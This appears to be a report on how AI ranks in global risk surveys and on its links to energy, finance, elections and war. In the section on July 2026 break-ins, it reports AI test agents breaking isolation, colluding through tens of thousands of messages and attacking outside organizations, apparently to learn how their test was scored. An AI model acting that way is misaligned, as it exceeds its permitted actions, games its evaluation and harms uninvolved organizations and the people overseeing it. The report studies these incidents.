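| World Economic Forum | Likeliest crisis, coming year | Same | Same | – | – | 13th | 8th |
| United Nations | Likelihood and severity, to 2050 | Mostly civil society and risk experts | Mainly amplifier | – | 17th of 28 | – | 11th of 28 |
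| United Nations | Preparedness now (28th is worst) | Same | Same | – | 21st of 28 | – | 24th of 28 |
| Allianz | Risk to companies, coming year | Customers, brokers, own staff | All three | 14th* | 12th* | 10th* | 2nd |
| AXA | Impact, five to ten years | Experts, mostly own staff | Not given | 4th | 4th | 4th | 1st |
| Bean and Hall | Effect on own organization, three years or more | Senior insurance and finance staff | Not given | 3rd, then 1st* | 1st* | 3rd* | 1st |
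| Policy Horizons Canada | Likelihood and impact, about six years away | Officials and experts | Mainly amplifier | – | 6th of 35 | – | – |
| RAND | Catastrophic risk, next decade | Own researchers | Amplifier and independent threat | – | No score | – | – |
| Cascade Institute | Number of systems affected, no set period | Own researchers | Separate stress and amplifier | – | – | Joint 1st of 14 | – |
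| UK Government | Likelihood and impact, two or five years | Officials | Amplifier and accelerant | No score | – | No score | No score |
| Eurasia Group | Likeliest political risks, coming year | Two authors | Amplifier and accelerant | 3rd* | 4th* | 8th* | 8th |
| Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists | Closeness to catastrophe, no set period | Board of experts | Amplifier and accelerant | No rank | No rank | No rank | No rank |

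### Why the ranks differ

AI ranked second among risks for the coming year in Allianz's 2026 poll and eighth in the Forum's. Allianz asks about harm to companies, and AI can ruin a company without making the world worse off. If a rival with better AI takes all of a firm's customers, the firm may go bankrupt while those customers pay less. Allianz also lets people name three risks, while the Forum lets them name only one, so it is hard to say how much of the gap comes from each difference.

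The effect of the time horizon is easier to isolate, because the Forum asks the same people about the same risks over two years and over ten. AI ranks 30th in the Forum's two-year list and fifth in its ten-year list. AXA's ranking, which puts AI first, covers five to ten years, so it is best compared with the Forum's ten-year list.

Ranking risks by severity is different from ranking them by lack of preparedness. In the UN's 2024 survey, climate inaction ranked first for importance, although respondents thought institutions were better prepared for it than for any other risk.

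In 2023, Eurasia Group ranked AI third, while the Forum's respondents ranked the item containing AI last for the two-year horizon. Eurasia Group's entry covered lost trust and political manipulation, while the Forum listed false information separately. Timing probably also contributed to the gap, because ChatGPT came out after the Forum had closed its survey but before Eurasia Group published its list.

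### Splitting one worry into three

Suppose 100 people each vote for the risk that worries them most, and 30 choose AI. The organizers then replace the AI item with three narrower ones. Nobody changes their mind, but the 30 people now have to choose among the three.

| Risk | With one AI item | With three AI items |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 30 votes (1st) | – |
| War | 25 votes (2nd) | 25 votes (1st) |
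| Climate change | 20 votes (3rd) | 20 votes (2nd) |
| Recession | 15 votes (4th) | 15 votes (3rd) |
| False information made with AI | – | 13 votes (4th) |
| Pandemic | 10 votes (5th) | 10 votes (5th) |
| Cyberattack with AI | – | 9 votes (6th) |
| AI accident | – | 8 votes (7th) |

In the second poll, AI still has 30 votes, but a headline would report that war came first and no AI risk made the top three.

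If people rate risks instead of voting, splitting AI into separate items lowers its rank only when they fear different harms. Suppose three people each rate AI 6 out of 7, but each is thinking of a different harm. After the split, each person gives 6 to the harm they fear and 3 to the other two. Each item then averages 4 and ranks below another risk that averages 5. If all three people had instead feared false information most, that item would still average 6 and keep AI's old rank.

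In the Forum's one-year question for 2026, AI received 4 per cent of the votes, false information 7 per cent and cyber insecurity 3 per cent. Combined, they would have 14 per cent, level with armed conflict in second place. That total may overstate concern about AI, because many people who chose false information or cyber insecurity may not have had AI in mind. Other risks would also rank higher if combined. Extreme weather, critical changes to Earth systems, resource shortages, biodiversity loss and pollution also add up to about 14 per cent.

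Organizations often split, merge and rename risks. *Evolution of the Global Risk Network Mean-Field Stability Point* (2017) found that around 20 of the Forum's risks disappeared or merged into others between 2013 and 2017, while one item on inflation or deflation became two. For 2026, the Forum renamed "cyber espionage and warfare" as "cyber insecurity", but its separate poll of business leaders listed cyber insecurity and cyber warfare as two risks. The United Nations started with more than 100 risks from over 40 reports and cut them to 28, so AI's place on its list, like its place on the Cascade Institute's, is not independent support for the other lists.

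### The break-ins of July 2026

The Forum closed its survey for the 2026 edition on 22 September 2025 and published the results on 14 January 2026. From 11 to 13 July 2026, nearly ten months after the survey closed, an attacker broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that the attacker was probably a large group of its own AI agents, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

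OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills. In a brief independent investigation published in August, METR, which evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR judged that they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had also broken into three real organizations during badly configured tests, some as early as April, as Anadolu Agency reports in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

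In these cases AI was an independent threat, since the companies wanted to test hacking skills but nobody had asked the agents to attack these outside organizations. The incidents show that such attacks can happen but not that they would cause global harm, so a careful respondent might raise AI's likelihood score a lot and its severity score only a little.

None of the 2026 poll results in the table could reflect public knowledge of the break-ins. AXA ran its survey in May and June, and the United Nations closed its second survey on 24 April. Because the UN published its results in September, readers could mistake the sharp rise in concern about AI for a reaction to the summer's news. If the Forum surveys people in August and September again, the news will probably sway the results in its 2027 edition, because respondents will answer while the story is fresh.

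The UN's scientific panel gave the closest warning in its first report, finished a few weeks before the attack. The panel wrote that AI agents could collude and that testing them one at a time wouldn't reveal it. Someone planning a test could have acted on that warning, but not on a rank of 11th or 30th.

### Pandemics in the rankings before 2020

Before COVID-19, the World Economic Forum also warned about pandemics more clearly in its writing than in its rankings. *The Global Risks Report 2019* (World Economic Forum, 2019) counted 12,012 outbreaks from 1980 to 2013 in a chapter on the subject and said they were becoming more frequent. The week that report was published, the Forum also said the world was "not prepared to respond to a significant pandemic threat" (World Economic Forum, 2019).

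Survey respondents had become less concerned about infectious disease by then. GARP, an association of risk managers, says the risk ranked second for impact in 2015, after outbreaks of swine flu and Ebola, but missed the top ten in January 2020. Down To Earth's *Infectious diseases bigger global threat than climate change* (2021) puts it tenth in the January 2020 ranking. Both may be right, because the Forum used to rank impact and likelihood separately.

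The 2020 report came out on 15 January, eight days before the lockdown of Wuhan, and didn't mention COVID-19 (Knutson, 2020, *The World Economic Forum on Pandemic Alert*). A year later, infectious disease ranked first for impact. In the 2025 and 2026 editions, it ranked 27th in the two-year outlook.

The Forum's president, Børge Brende, later said that the danger of a pandemic had grown while its rank fell. StrategicRISK's *The COVID-19 pandemic shows we must reduce our blind spots to risk* quotes his explanation that people "feel most threatened by what feels closest". The rank rose after Ebola, fell before 2020 and rose again in 2021, which fits his explanation.

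Still, one pandemic doesn't prove that the low rank was a mistake. Suppose experts rank every risk correctly, and the 20 at the bottom of the list each have an independent 3 per cent chance of causing a crisis in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does so is about 46 per cent (1 − 0.97²⁰), so crises from the bottom of the list would be common. Likewise, a serious AI crisis within two years wouldn't by itself show that respondents were wrong to rank AI 30th over that period.

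### Two decades of lists compared with events

*Multi-decadal analysis of major global risk assessments reveals consistent biases*, a preprint, compares likelihood ratings in the World Economic Forum's reports from 2006 to 2024 with historical shocks. In most risk categories, the two did not match.

This is probably the best evidence so far that the rankings predict poorly, but it depends on what counts as a shock. *Supervised Learning of the Global Risk Network Activation from Media Event Reports* (2019) notes that most risk events are local and have regional effects, so researchers must decide when a war or an outbreak becomes global. The Forum says it doesn't make predictions. AI's rank also has very little history to test, since AI has been a separate item only since the 2024 edition.

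The record on particular risks is mixed. The World Economic Forum's *9 years of the Global Risks report* (2015) found that geopolitical conflict had reached the top five for impact only once, in 2011. Ten years later, respondents chose armed conflict as the most likely crisis of 2025. Earlier respondents did better on the economy, since economic risks already dominated the rankings in 2007, the year before the financial crisis peaked.

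Respondents seem better at recognizing a danger than at judging when it will become urgent. They noticed geoeconomic confrontation early, ranking it ninth on the ten-year list in the 2022 and 2023 editions. But it was only ninth on the two-year list in the 2025 edition, and it rose to first after a year of uncertainty about trade policy.

Eurasia Group's forecasts should be easier to check because each covers a single year. Its subsidiary GZERO Media reviewed the 2024 list in *A look back at the Top Risks of 2024*, with a note that Willis Sparks had contributed to the Top Risks reports for 20 years. On "Ungoverned AI", the review said that AI had distorted politics in Romania, South Korea and Pakistan, and that far greater disruption surely lay ahead. It didn't assess the prediction that AI would outpace attempts to govern it. Eurasia Group acknowledged in its 2025 report that the European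 Union, the Council of Europe and the United Nations had made some progress on governance in 2024, though not enough to keep up.

Bremmer and Kupchan could make their forecasts much easier to judge by naming events and giving probabilities. For "AI eats its users", they might have given, in January, a 70 per cent chance that at least three of the five largest AI companies would be selling advertising inside chatbot answers by the end of the year. An outsider could then check the forecast in December. After enough such forecasts, readers would know how far to trust new ones.

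## Data centres as a link from AI to climate, power grids and finance

Lists of risks are hard to test against events, but researchers can test some of the causal claims behind them one link at a time. The most physical link is AI's need for data centres, which use electricity and water, add to emissions and strain local supplies. Companies are also borrowing heavily to build data centres, which ties AI to the financial system. AI's share of the world's electricity use is smaller than some assessments suggest, but the strain on supplies is much greater in the few places where data centres cluster.

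### AI's share of the world's electricity

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, estimates in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025 and will use about 950 TWh in 2030. A terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours. The world used 28,600 TWh in 2025, according to Infobae's *La capacidad eléctrica mundial crecerá más del doble en la próxima década* (2026), so data centres accounted for about 1.7 per cent of that.

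Much of that has nothing to do with AI, since data centres also store files, stream films and run ordinary company software. In the IEA presentation *Key questions on energy and AI*, Kauf (2026) expects consumption to triple in AI-focused data centres between 2025 and 2030 and to grow by 40 per cent in the others. Given total consumption of 485 TWh in 2025 and a projected 950 TWh in 2030, these growth rates imply that AI-focused centres used about 169 TWh in 2025 (solving 3A + 1.4 × (485 − A) = 950 for A).

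| | 2025 | Share of world use | 2030 | Share of world use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-focused data centres | 169 TWh | 0.6% | 508 TWh | 1.5% |
| Other data centres | 316 TWh | 1.1% | 442 TWh | 1.3% |
| All data centres | 485 TWh | 1.7% | 950 TWh | 2.8% |

The shares for 2030 assume that world demand reaches 30,700 TWh in 2027, as the IEA expects, and then grows by 3.7 per cent a year. The split is approximate, partly because some AI runs in ordinary data centres. But the table implies that AI data centres will add 339 TWh a year by 2030, close to the forecast of about 350 TWh in the IEA's later *World Energy Outlook 2026*, according to TRT Haber's *Uluslararası Enerji Ajansı uyardı*. The outlook's total for 2030 is slightly higher than the table's, at 1,000 TWh, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026).

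On these figures, AI-focused data centres account for about 6 per cent of the growth in world electricity use from 2025 to 2030. The rest comes from other uses, including air conditioning and electric vehicles.

The World Economic Forum says in its 2026 report that data centres alone could use up to 20 per cent of the world's electricity by 2030–2035, citing a Pennsylvania State University blog post. Twenty per cent of demand in 2030 would be about 6,800 TWh, seven times the IEA's projection for data centres. Even if data centres' consumption doubled again between 2030 and 2035, their share would be under 5 per cent.

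The IEA's figures are also estimates. Science News' *Generative AI is an energy hog* reports that technology companies release little information, so researchers rely on proxies such as Nvidia's production of AI servers. The IEA uses server shipments and satellite images of building sites. These methods leave room for error, but hardly enough to explain a sevenfold gap.

### Up to 4,600 times more energy than what?

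The World Economic Forum also says that generative AI models can use up to 4,600 times more energy than "traditional software". It cites *Exploring the sustainable scaling of AI dilemma*, in which Desroches, Chauvin and colleagues (2025) compared generative AI with older kinds of AI, not with traditional software. They estimated that one chat reply from Llama 405B, a very large model, takes 17.3 watt-hours, while an older language model built for a single task takes 0.0037, which gives the ratio of roughly 4,600. For Llama 8B, a much smaller chat model, the ratio is only 25.

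Their other estimates vary widely depending on which models are compared. Llama 405B uses about 55 times as much energy per task as an older model that analyses images, and about 500,000 times as much as a model that analyses tables of numbers. Llama 8B uses less than a third as much as the image model.

AI's total energy use depends on how often people use each model as well as on these ratios. The ratios also date quickly, since the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold each year, according to the IEA. If simple AI text queries replaced every conventional internet search, they would use less than 4 TWh a year, under 1 per cent of what data centres use now. The IEA is more concerned about video and AI agents, which can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy per request than simple text.

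### From electricity to emissions

The IEA expects data centres' emissions to double to around 350 million tonnes a year by 2035, or about 2 per cent of the global electricity sector's emissions. This implies about 175 million tonnes now. TRT Haber reports that the newer outlook expects a 70 per cent rise by 2030, which would bring the total to about 300 million.

AI's contribution to emissions depends on how its electricity is generated. The IEA expects gas to supply about 60 per cent of the electricity for American data centres by 2030, and coal to supply about half of the electricity for China's AI data centres. Gas plants typically emit about 0.4 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour and coal plants about 0.9. The table shows emissions under three possible electricity mixes for the 508 TWh that AI-focused data centres would use in 2030. It counts the remaining electricity in the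 American and Chinese mixes as emission-free.

| Electricity for all AI-focused data centres in 2030 | Kilograms per kilowatt-hour | Million tonnes a year |
|---|---|---|
| American mix, 60% gas | 0.24 | 120 |
| Average for all data centres, from the IEA's projections | 0.3 | 150 |
| Chinese mix, half coal | 0.45 | 230 |

These figures leave out the manufacture of servers, which causes about 5 per cent of emissions in Desroches and colleagues' model of a large company's AI use.

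An average mix can also understate the emissions that AI causes. Suppose a region gets half its electricity from solar panels and half from coal, and someone builds a data centre there. The solar panels already produce all they can, so coal has to supply all the extra electricity. The average overstates emissions if the data centre's owner pays for a wind farm that nobody would otherwise have built. Both occur in practice. Technology companies are the largest corporate buyers of renewable power, but demand from data centres is also delaying the closure of some American coal plants.

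On any of these assumptions, AI amplifies climate change, though so far by a small amount. Its effect could last longer than the AI boom, because a gas plant built for a data centre can run for decades. TRT Haber reports plans for about 180 gigawatts (GW) of new gas plants linked to American data centres, almost as much as the European Union's gas capacity. Companies will probably not build all of these plants.

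### The $20 billion health bill

Burning fuel also releases fine particles and gases that damage the lungs and heart. The World Economic Forum says that pollution from AI-related infrastructure could impose a public-health burden of over $20 billion a year in the United States by 2028. *Health-Informed Computing* (Han, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which the Forum cites under an earlier title, estimates $20.9 billion if data centres grow quickly and $11.7 billion if they grow slowly, compared with an estimated $6.7 billion in 2023.

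The Forum's wording differs from the paper in two other ways. The paper's estimates cover all American data centres, including those that do no AI work. They cover only power stations and the data centres' backup generators, whereas the Forum lists manufacturing and electronic waste among the causes.

The slower of the two growth scenarios fits the IEA's projections much better. According to the IEA, the United States accounted for 45 per cent of data centres' electricity use worldwide in 2024. If that share held, the IEA's projections would imply that American data centres use about 330 TWh in 2028, close to the 325 TWh in the slower scenario and far below the 580 TWh in the faster one. AI-focused centres would account for a little under half of the 330 TWh if their share in the United States matched the world average. AI's part of the health cost would then be $5 billion to $6 billion.

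Han and colleagues used a US Environmental Protection Agency screening model, which estimates how pollution spreads and how many people it harms. They didn't observe any illness, and the model's projections of other pollution are based on rules from 2018. They describe the national burden as modest, since data centres caused only about 1.3 per cent of the health costs of fuel burning at American power stations, factories and other stationary sources in 2023. But the cost per household in the worst-affected county was about seven times the national average. People in several West Virginia counties suffer because local coal plants help to power data centres in Virginia.

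The paper also describes how a power crisis could cause an air-pollution crisis, the kind of interaction that polycrisis researchers look for. Virginia's data centres have emergency diesel generators that normally run for only a few hours a year. At 10 per cent of their permitted emissions, the generators cause an estimated $220 million to $300 million a year in health costs. During a long regional blackout they could reach their full permitted emissions, and the cost would rise to between $2.2 billion and $3 billion. The pollution would come while hospitals were coping with the blackout.

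### Full grids, higher bills and dry taps

Most of the strain that data centres put on power grids is not visible in world averages. Nearly half of American data-centre capacity is in five regional clusters. Asianet Newsable reports that planned data centres in Northern Virginia, Texas, Denmark and Finland would need far more power than local grids can currently supply. IET EngX's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030* says that 140 proposed schemes in the United Kingdom could need 50 GW, more than the country's current peak demand of 45 GW.

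These figures exaggerate what will happen, because the IEA doesn't expect developers to build everything they propose. The proposals still affect grid companies, which have to decide years in advance where to put new lines. AI data centres can also change their power use by more than half of their rated capacity within a second, so they need batteries to smooth the swings. The IEA thinks the same batteries could help stabilize the grid if operators had the right incentives.

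Data centres can raise or lower electricity prices. Suppose a town's grid costs $100 million a year and carries a billion kilowatt-hours, or 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. A data centre then adds a quarter to demand. If the grid has room, the cost falls to 8 cents per kilowatt-hour ($100 million ÷ 1.25 billion). If the town has to spend another $50 million a year on lines and equipment, the cost rises to 12 cents. If the town makes that investment but the data centre never opens, the other customers pay 15 cents.

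Kauf compares changes in electricity demand and real retail prices between 2019 and 2024 across American states, the European Union and parts of Asia, and concludes that growing demand doesn't necessarily mean higher prices. This evidence is useful, but it stops just before electricity use by AI-focused data centres rose by 50 per cent in 2025. The World Economic Forum says that prices have already risen sharply for some communities near new data centres. These findings can both be true because the effect of demand on prices depends on spare capacity and on who pays for grid upgrades.

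The evidence on water is weaker. The Forum warns that health could suffer from water insecurity where many data centres use water for cooling. Global totals are of little help in judging this local risk, partly because nearly 30 per cent of the water use in Desroches and colleagues' model comes from making the equipment, which may happen on another continent. Yearly totals can also hide shortages on hot days. Suppose a town can supply 50 million litres a day. Residents normally use 30 million and a data centre uses 2 million, about 6 per cent of the total. On the hottest day of the year, residents use 46 million and the data centre uses 8 million, leaving the town 4 million litres short.

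### What AI could save

AI can also reduce energy use, for example by finding faults in power grids or adjusting factory machines. The IEA estimates that well-documented uses could save over 13 exajoules by 2035, or 3 per cent of the energy that final users consume worldwide, if barriers to wider adoption fall.

The emissions this would avoid depend on which fuel people save. Burning gas releases about 56 million tonnes of carbon dioxide per exajoule, and burning coal about 95 million. Saving only gas would therefore avoid around 730 million tonnes a year and saving only coal about 1.2 billion, while saving mainly electricity from wind and solar power would avoid much less. If the fuel were gas, the world would have to achieve nearly half of the potential saving to offset the 350 million tonnes from data centres in 2035.

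That is far from certain. Energy companies told the IEA that a lack of digital skills was their main obstacle to using more AI. Policies that promote AI in the energy sector cover less than half of the world's energy demand. According to Eco-Business, AI's energy demand is outpacing the deployment of AI-based climate solutions.

The savings also do not necessarily require the emissions. A program that monitors a power transformer may have more in common with the older, frugal models that Desroches and colleagues describe than with a large chatbot, so much of the saving might be possible without most of the new data centres.

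According to the rebound objection, efficiency makes energy-intensive technologies cheaper, so people use them more. Pachot and Patissier (2022), in *Towards Sustainable Artificial Intelligence*, argued that efforts to make AI more efficient had encouraged developers to build more complex models. The more recent figures are consistent with a rebound. If energy per task falls to a tenth in a year while total consumption rises by half, people are running the equivalent of 15 times as many tasks. Some of that growth would have happened without the efficiency gains, so not all of it is rebound.

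A larger rebound could come through economic growth. The IEA estimates that if AI makes the world richer, it could raise energy demand in 2035 by 1 to 4 per cent. The possible 3 per cent saving refers to a different total, so the two figures can't be subtracted exactly, but they are close enough that AI could either raise or lower energy use overall. The IEA expects energy policies and technologies to matter much more than AI-driven growth.

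*Tackling "AI against sustainability"* (2026) points out that estimates of AI's benefits tend to leave out applications that harm the environment. For instance, a program that helps an oil company extract more oil might use little electricity and still cause large emissions.

### Borrowed money and expensive shares

Data centres could also cause harm if AI falls short of their investors' expectations. The largest technology companies' capital spending exceeded $400 billion in 2025, and the IEA expects it to grow by 75 per cent in 2026. Five of them now spend more than the world invests in oil and gas production. The IEA says the companies can no longer fund all this spending from their own resources.

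The World Economic Forum cites an estimate that companies building AI infrastructure could issue $1.5 trillion of investment-grade bonds over five years. Some also borrow through special-purpose vehicles, separate companies set up for a single project, which outsiders find hard to assess. A fall in share prices mainly hurts shareholders, who knew they were taking a risk, but unpaid debts also hurt lenders who thought they were being careful.

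In October 2025, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) found in its *Global Financial Stability Report* (2025) that the prices of shares and other risky assets had become stretched, and warned that a sudden fall could force investors who had borrowed money to sell. The Irish Times' *Stock market 'concentration risk' now higher than dot-com bubble period, IMF warns* (2025) reports that the American stock market was more concentrated in a few companies than it had been in the late 1990s. The Bank of England also warned that markets could fall if enthusiasm for AI cooled, according to Scottish Financial News' *IMF and Bank of England warn of AI-driven market correction*.

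Such a fall could spread through investors who borrowed to buy shares. Suppose a few technology companies make up 30 per cent of a share index, close to the proportion that Collins gave in his study of Canadian financial institutions. If their shares lose half their value and all other shares lose 10 per cent, the index falls by 22 per cent (0.3 × 50 + 0.7 × 10). An investor who held $100 of the index, $60 of it bought with borrowed money, now has $78 of shares and still owes $60, so her own money has shrunk from $40 to $18. Her shares were worth 2.5 times her own money before the fall and are worth more than four times her own money after it. To get back to 2.5, she has to sell $33 of shares and repay part of the loan. If many investors do the same, prices fall again.

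The damage could then reach people who own no shares. InvestorDaily's *IMF flags tech boom, repricing threats rising* quotes the IMF as saying that gains on technology shares have supported consumer spending. That spending would presumably weaken if the gains disappeared. Companies might also cancel data centres and lay off builders. BusinessWorld reports that, according to the IMF, close ties between banks and less-regulated financial firms could increase losses. This is not inevitable, since central banks could lend freely and governments could support spending, as they did in 2008.

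A crash would also reduce emissions and the strain on grids, because there would be fewer data centres. Polycrisis diagrams tend to leave out this effect, in which a financial crisis eases an environmental one. But some power plants and lines would already have been built, and other customers might have to pay for them.

Recent evidence suggests that losses don't always spread. Asianet Newsable reports that a fund investing in AI infrastructure suppliers lost over 43 per cent of its value in 2026, while a wider data-centre fund gained over 9 per cent. This evidence is limited, because a collapse in the largest technology companies would affect far more investors.

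Other crises could still set off a crash. The subtitle of the IMF's April *Global Financial Stability Report* (2026) mentions the war in the Middle East and "amplification risks". A war that raised energy prices could lead to inflation and higher interest rates, making data centres more expensive to run and to finance.

AI's role in this financial risk is hard to classify. The danger comes from what investors believe about AI, and without AI they might have bid up something else, as they once did with railways. AI is therefore an amplifier at most. Survey respondents don't seem to connect AI with a burst asset bubble, since the Forum's map of AI's links leaves that risk out, even though its chapter on the economy describes a bubble that AI spending could cause.

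The financial danger is also hard to reconcile with the Forum's fears about jobs. A crash is most likely if AI earns much less than investors expect, while mass unemployment is most likely if AI can do most office work. The Forum suggests both could happen if workers who lose their jobs to AI stop paying into pension funds that buy technology shares. Otherwise, an assessment that counts both dangers in full includes two outcomes that probably won't happen together.

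### Measured, projected and conjectured

| Link | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| More AI use raises data centres' electricity use | Measured, with gaps | Server shipments, satellite images and some company data |
| Electricity use doubles by 2030 and emissions rise by 70% | Projected | IEA models, which depend on investment and supplies of equipment |
| Data centres strain local grids | Measured for connection delays, projected for new sites | Grid capacity and developers' plans |
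| Data centres raise electricity prices | Measured in some places, conjectured as a general rule | Local reports, no consistent pattern from 2019 to 2024 |
| Pollution from data centres harms health | Projected | A screening model, without observed illness |
| Data centres cause water shortages | Conjectured | A plausible mechanism, but few local data |
| AI saves more energy than it uses | Conjectured | A projected potential, with an uncertain rebound |
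| AI investment makes share prices more concentrated | Measured | Company accounts and market prices |
| A fall in AI shares causes a wider crisis | Conjectured | Known mechanisms and past crashes |

Companies could fill some of the data gaps with little effort by publishing each data centre's monthly electricity and water use, along with the share that goes to AI. Local officials could then anticipate shortages, and researchers would no longer have to estimate AI's consumption from server sales.

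## Testing the links from AI to armed conflict and false information

AI's effects on what people believe and on whether countries go to war cannot be measured as directly as a data centre's electricity use. The World Economic Forum and most other assessors still treat false information and conflict as main routes from AI to wider crises. The evidence is much better for the early links in both chains than for the later ones. AI makes forgeries cheap to produce, it out-argues champion debaters in text, and armies use it to find targets faster. But studies of the 2024 elections found little sign that AI changed the results, and most of the evidence that it might escalate a war comes from war games.

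### The elections of 2024

For AI-made false information to become part of a polycrisis, somebody has to make a false claim, it has to reach many people, and they have to believe it and behave differently as a result. Society then has to become worse at handling another crisis, such as an epidemic.

The 2024 elections tested most of this chain. *AI and the 2024 Elections* (Schneier on Security, 2024) reports that about 3.7 billion people in 72 countries were eligible to vote that year. It also cites a Pew survey in which nearly eight times as many Americans expected AI to be used mostly for bad purposes in the election as expected it to be used mostly for good ones.

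Fakes were easy to make. A Democratic consultant commissioned an automated phone call that imitated President Joe Biden's voice. According to Michigan Public (2024), he said he wanted to raise the alarm about AI, was fined $6 million, and faced criminal charges in New Hampshire.

AI-generated content had limited reach in European elections in 2024. The Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, found only 27 viral pieces during the British, French and European Parliament elections, according to PetaPixel's *AI-Generated Images and Deepfakes Had Little Effect on 2024 Elections* (2024). CTech reported that exposure was limited to small groups who already agreed with the message. In a separate British survey, 5.7 per cent of respondents said they had seen a political deepfake. The true figure could be higher, because people don't notice a good deepfake.

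The Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* explains that AI lowers the cost of making false content but not the cost of distributing it. A campaigner who can make 10,000 fake videos in a day still needs accounts that people follow. In PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*, the social scientist Herbert Chang says that on platforms like Instagram, accounts with large followings used AI less. Tech Brew's *What happened to the AI election* (2024) reports that OpenAI shut down more than 20 influence operations that used its products, but noted that they hadn't gained much traction.

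The findings on belief are more worrying. PetaPixel reports that social media users were more likely to mistake real photos for AI-generated ones than the other way round. This partly supports the Forum's fear that politicians will dismiss real scandals as fakes.

The Turing Institute found that AI-made disinformation had no measurable effect on the result of the 2024 American election, and R Street Institute's *AI and the 2024 Election Part III* reached a similar conclusion. An effect too small to measure could still decide a very close race. A survey of 2,000 people has a margin of error of about two percentage points, so it could not reliably detect a fake that changed one vote in a thousand. But an effect large enough to overwhelm elections, as many people had feared, would probably have been visible.

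R Street also notes that a candidate's supporters have every reason to expose a fake that attacks the candidate, but no group has the same reason to expose false claims about how officials run an election. The government itself had to rebut one such video, about Bucks County, Pennsylvania. Even so, public confidence in the election process rebounded strongly in 2024, whereas the last link in the chain implies that it should have fallen.

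These findings are hard to reconcile with the UN scientific panel's statement that deepfakes have "heavily influenced" elections. However, the findings cover only a few rich countries and the tools of 2024, when the main worry was fake pictures, voices and videos. Campaigns and covert influence operations now reportedly use AI to hold text conversations with the public, which may change minds more effectively.

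### Chatbots against champion debaters

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on persuasion, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, then rated it again after a text conversation with an AI or a human who tried to persuade them. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and participants were not told whether their partner was an AI or a human. The researchers compared the changes in their ratings with those of people who had chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

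| Human persuaders | Number | Effect of the humans (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had strong advantages. All had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Many then returned for eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They improved by about one point, a change small enough to be due to chance.

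AI seems to have won mainly because it wrote more and replied faster. It averaged 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited AI to roughly human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of about 37.

In the experiments, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants were very bad at noticing when a partner's claims were wrong. An AI that is careless with facts may therefore be about as persuasive as a careful one. Some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, while others were much less accurate.

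The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting participants donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 professional canvassers. Compared with a non-political chat, the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by about 7 pence.

Most of these effects faded. In September 2026 the researchers contacted participants again, and 2,782 from the first three experiments rated their proposals a second time, usually about ten months after the conversation. Among them, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. After about four and a half months, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

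### From one conversation to a whole electorate

Evidence that a chatbot can persuade people in a conversation doesn't establish that it can harm a whole country, partly because most people will never have that conversation. If a campaign gets 2 per cent of voters to spend 14 minutes with its chatbot, an effect of 12.9 points moves the average opinion of the electorate by about 0.26 points (0.02 × 12.9). The 1.9 points that remained months later move it by about 0.04. If a rival campaign does the same for the other side, much of that shift may cancel out. Real voters can also end the chat, whereas the participants had volunteered and received about £12 an hour.

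Persuasion isn't necessarily harmful. If a chatbot uses facts to talk people out of false beliefs about vaccines, it makes the public better informed. The harm depends on whether the claims are true and on what people would otherwise have heard, which might have been a misleading advertisement.

The experiments also measured opinions on ten policies, not the health of public debate. If half the country became certain that every recording was fake, or two parties no longer agreed on how many people had died in a flood, the country would be harder to govern, even though opinions on tax or transport might not change.

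There is still good reason to worry about the whole electorate, because the Knight Institute's argument about distribution applies to somebody who has to find an audience, and hundreds of millions of people already talk to general-purpose chatbots every week. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that the companies behind these chatbots could influence contests by deciding which positions their models will argue for. If half of all voters used the same chatbot and it moved each of them by one point, the average would move by half a point, about 13 times the lasting effect of the campaign in the earlier example. No rival campaign would automatically cancel it out. Repeated conversations might also make the effects last, but nobody has tested this yet.

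The link from false information to a weaker response to other crises has the least support. People who distrust their health ministry may plausibly ignore its advice in a pandemic. To show that AI makes this worse, researchers would need to compare, for example, vaccination rates in places with more and less exposure to AI-made falsehoods. Neither the election studies nor the persuasion experiments make this kind of comparison. The Forum's ranking of false information doesn't isolate AI's effect either, because it covers falsehoods from any source.

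### AI in current wars

The assessments describe four ways AI could make war more likely or more severe. The best documented is that it could leave less time for decisions. It could also misread warnings, give advice that officers trust too much, or draw states into a race.

American forces use the Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sources and helps identify targets. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that an army corps with 20 people using the system matched the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 support staff. In the war against Iran, the system reportedly cut the time needed to get information to senior commanders from hours or days to minutes, and helped the United States attack thousands of targets in a short time.

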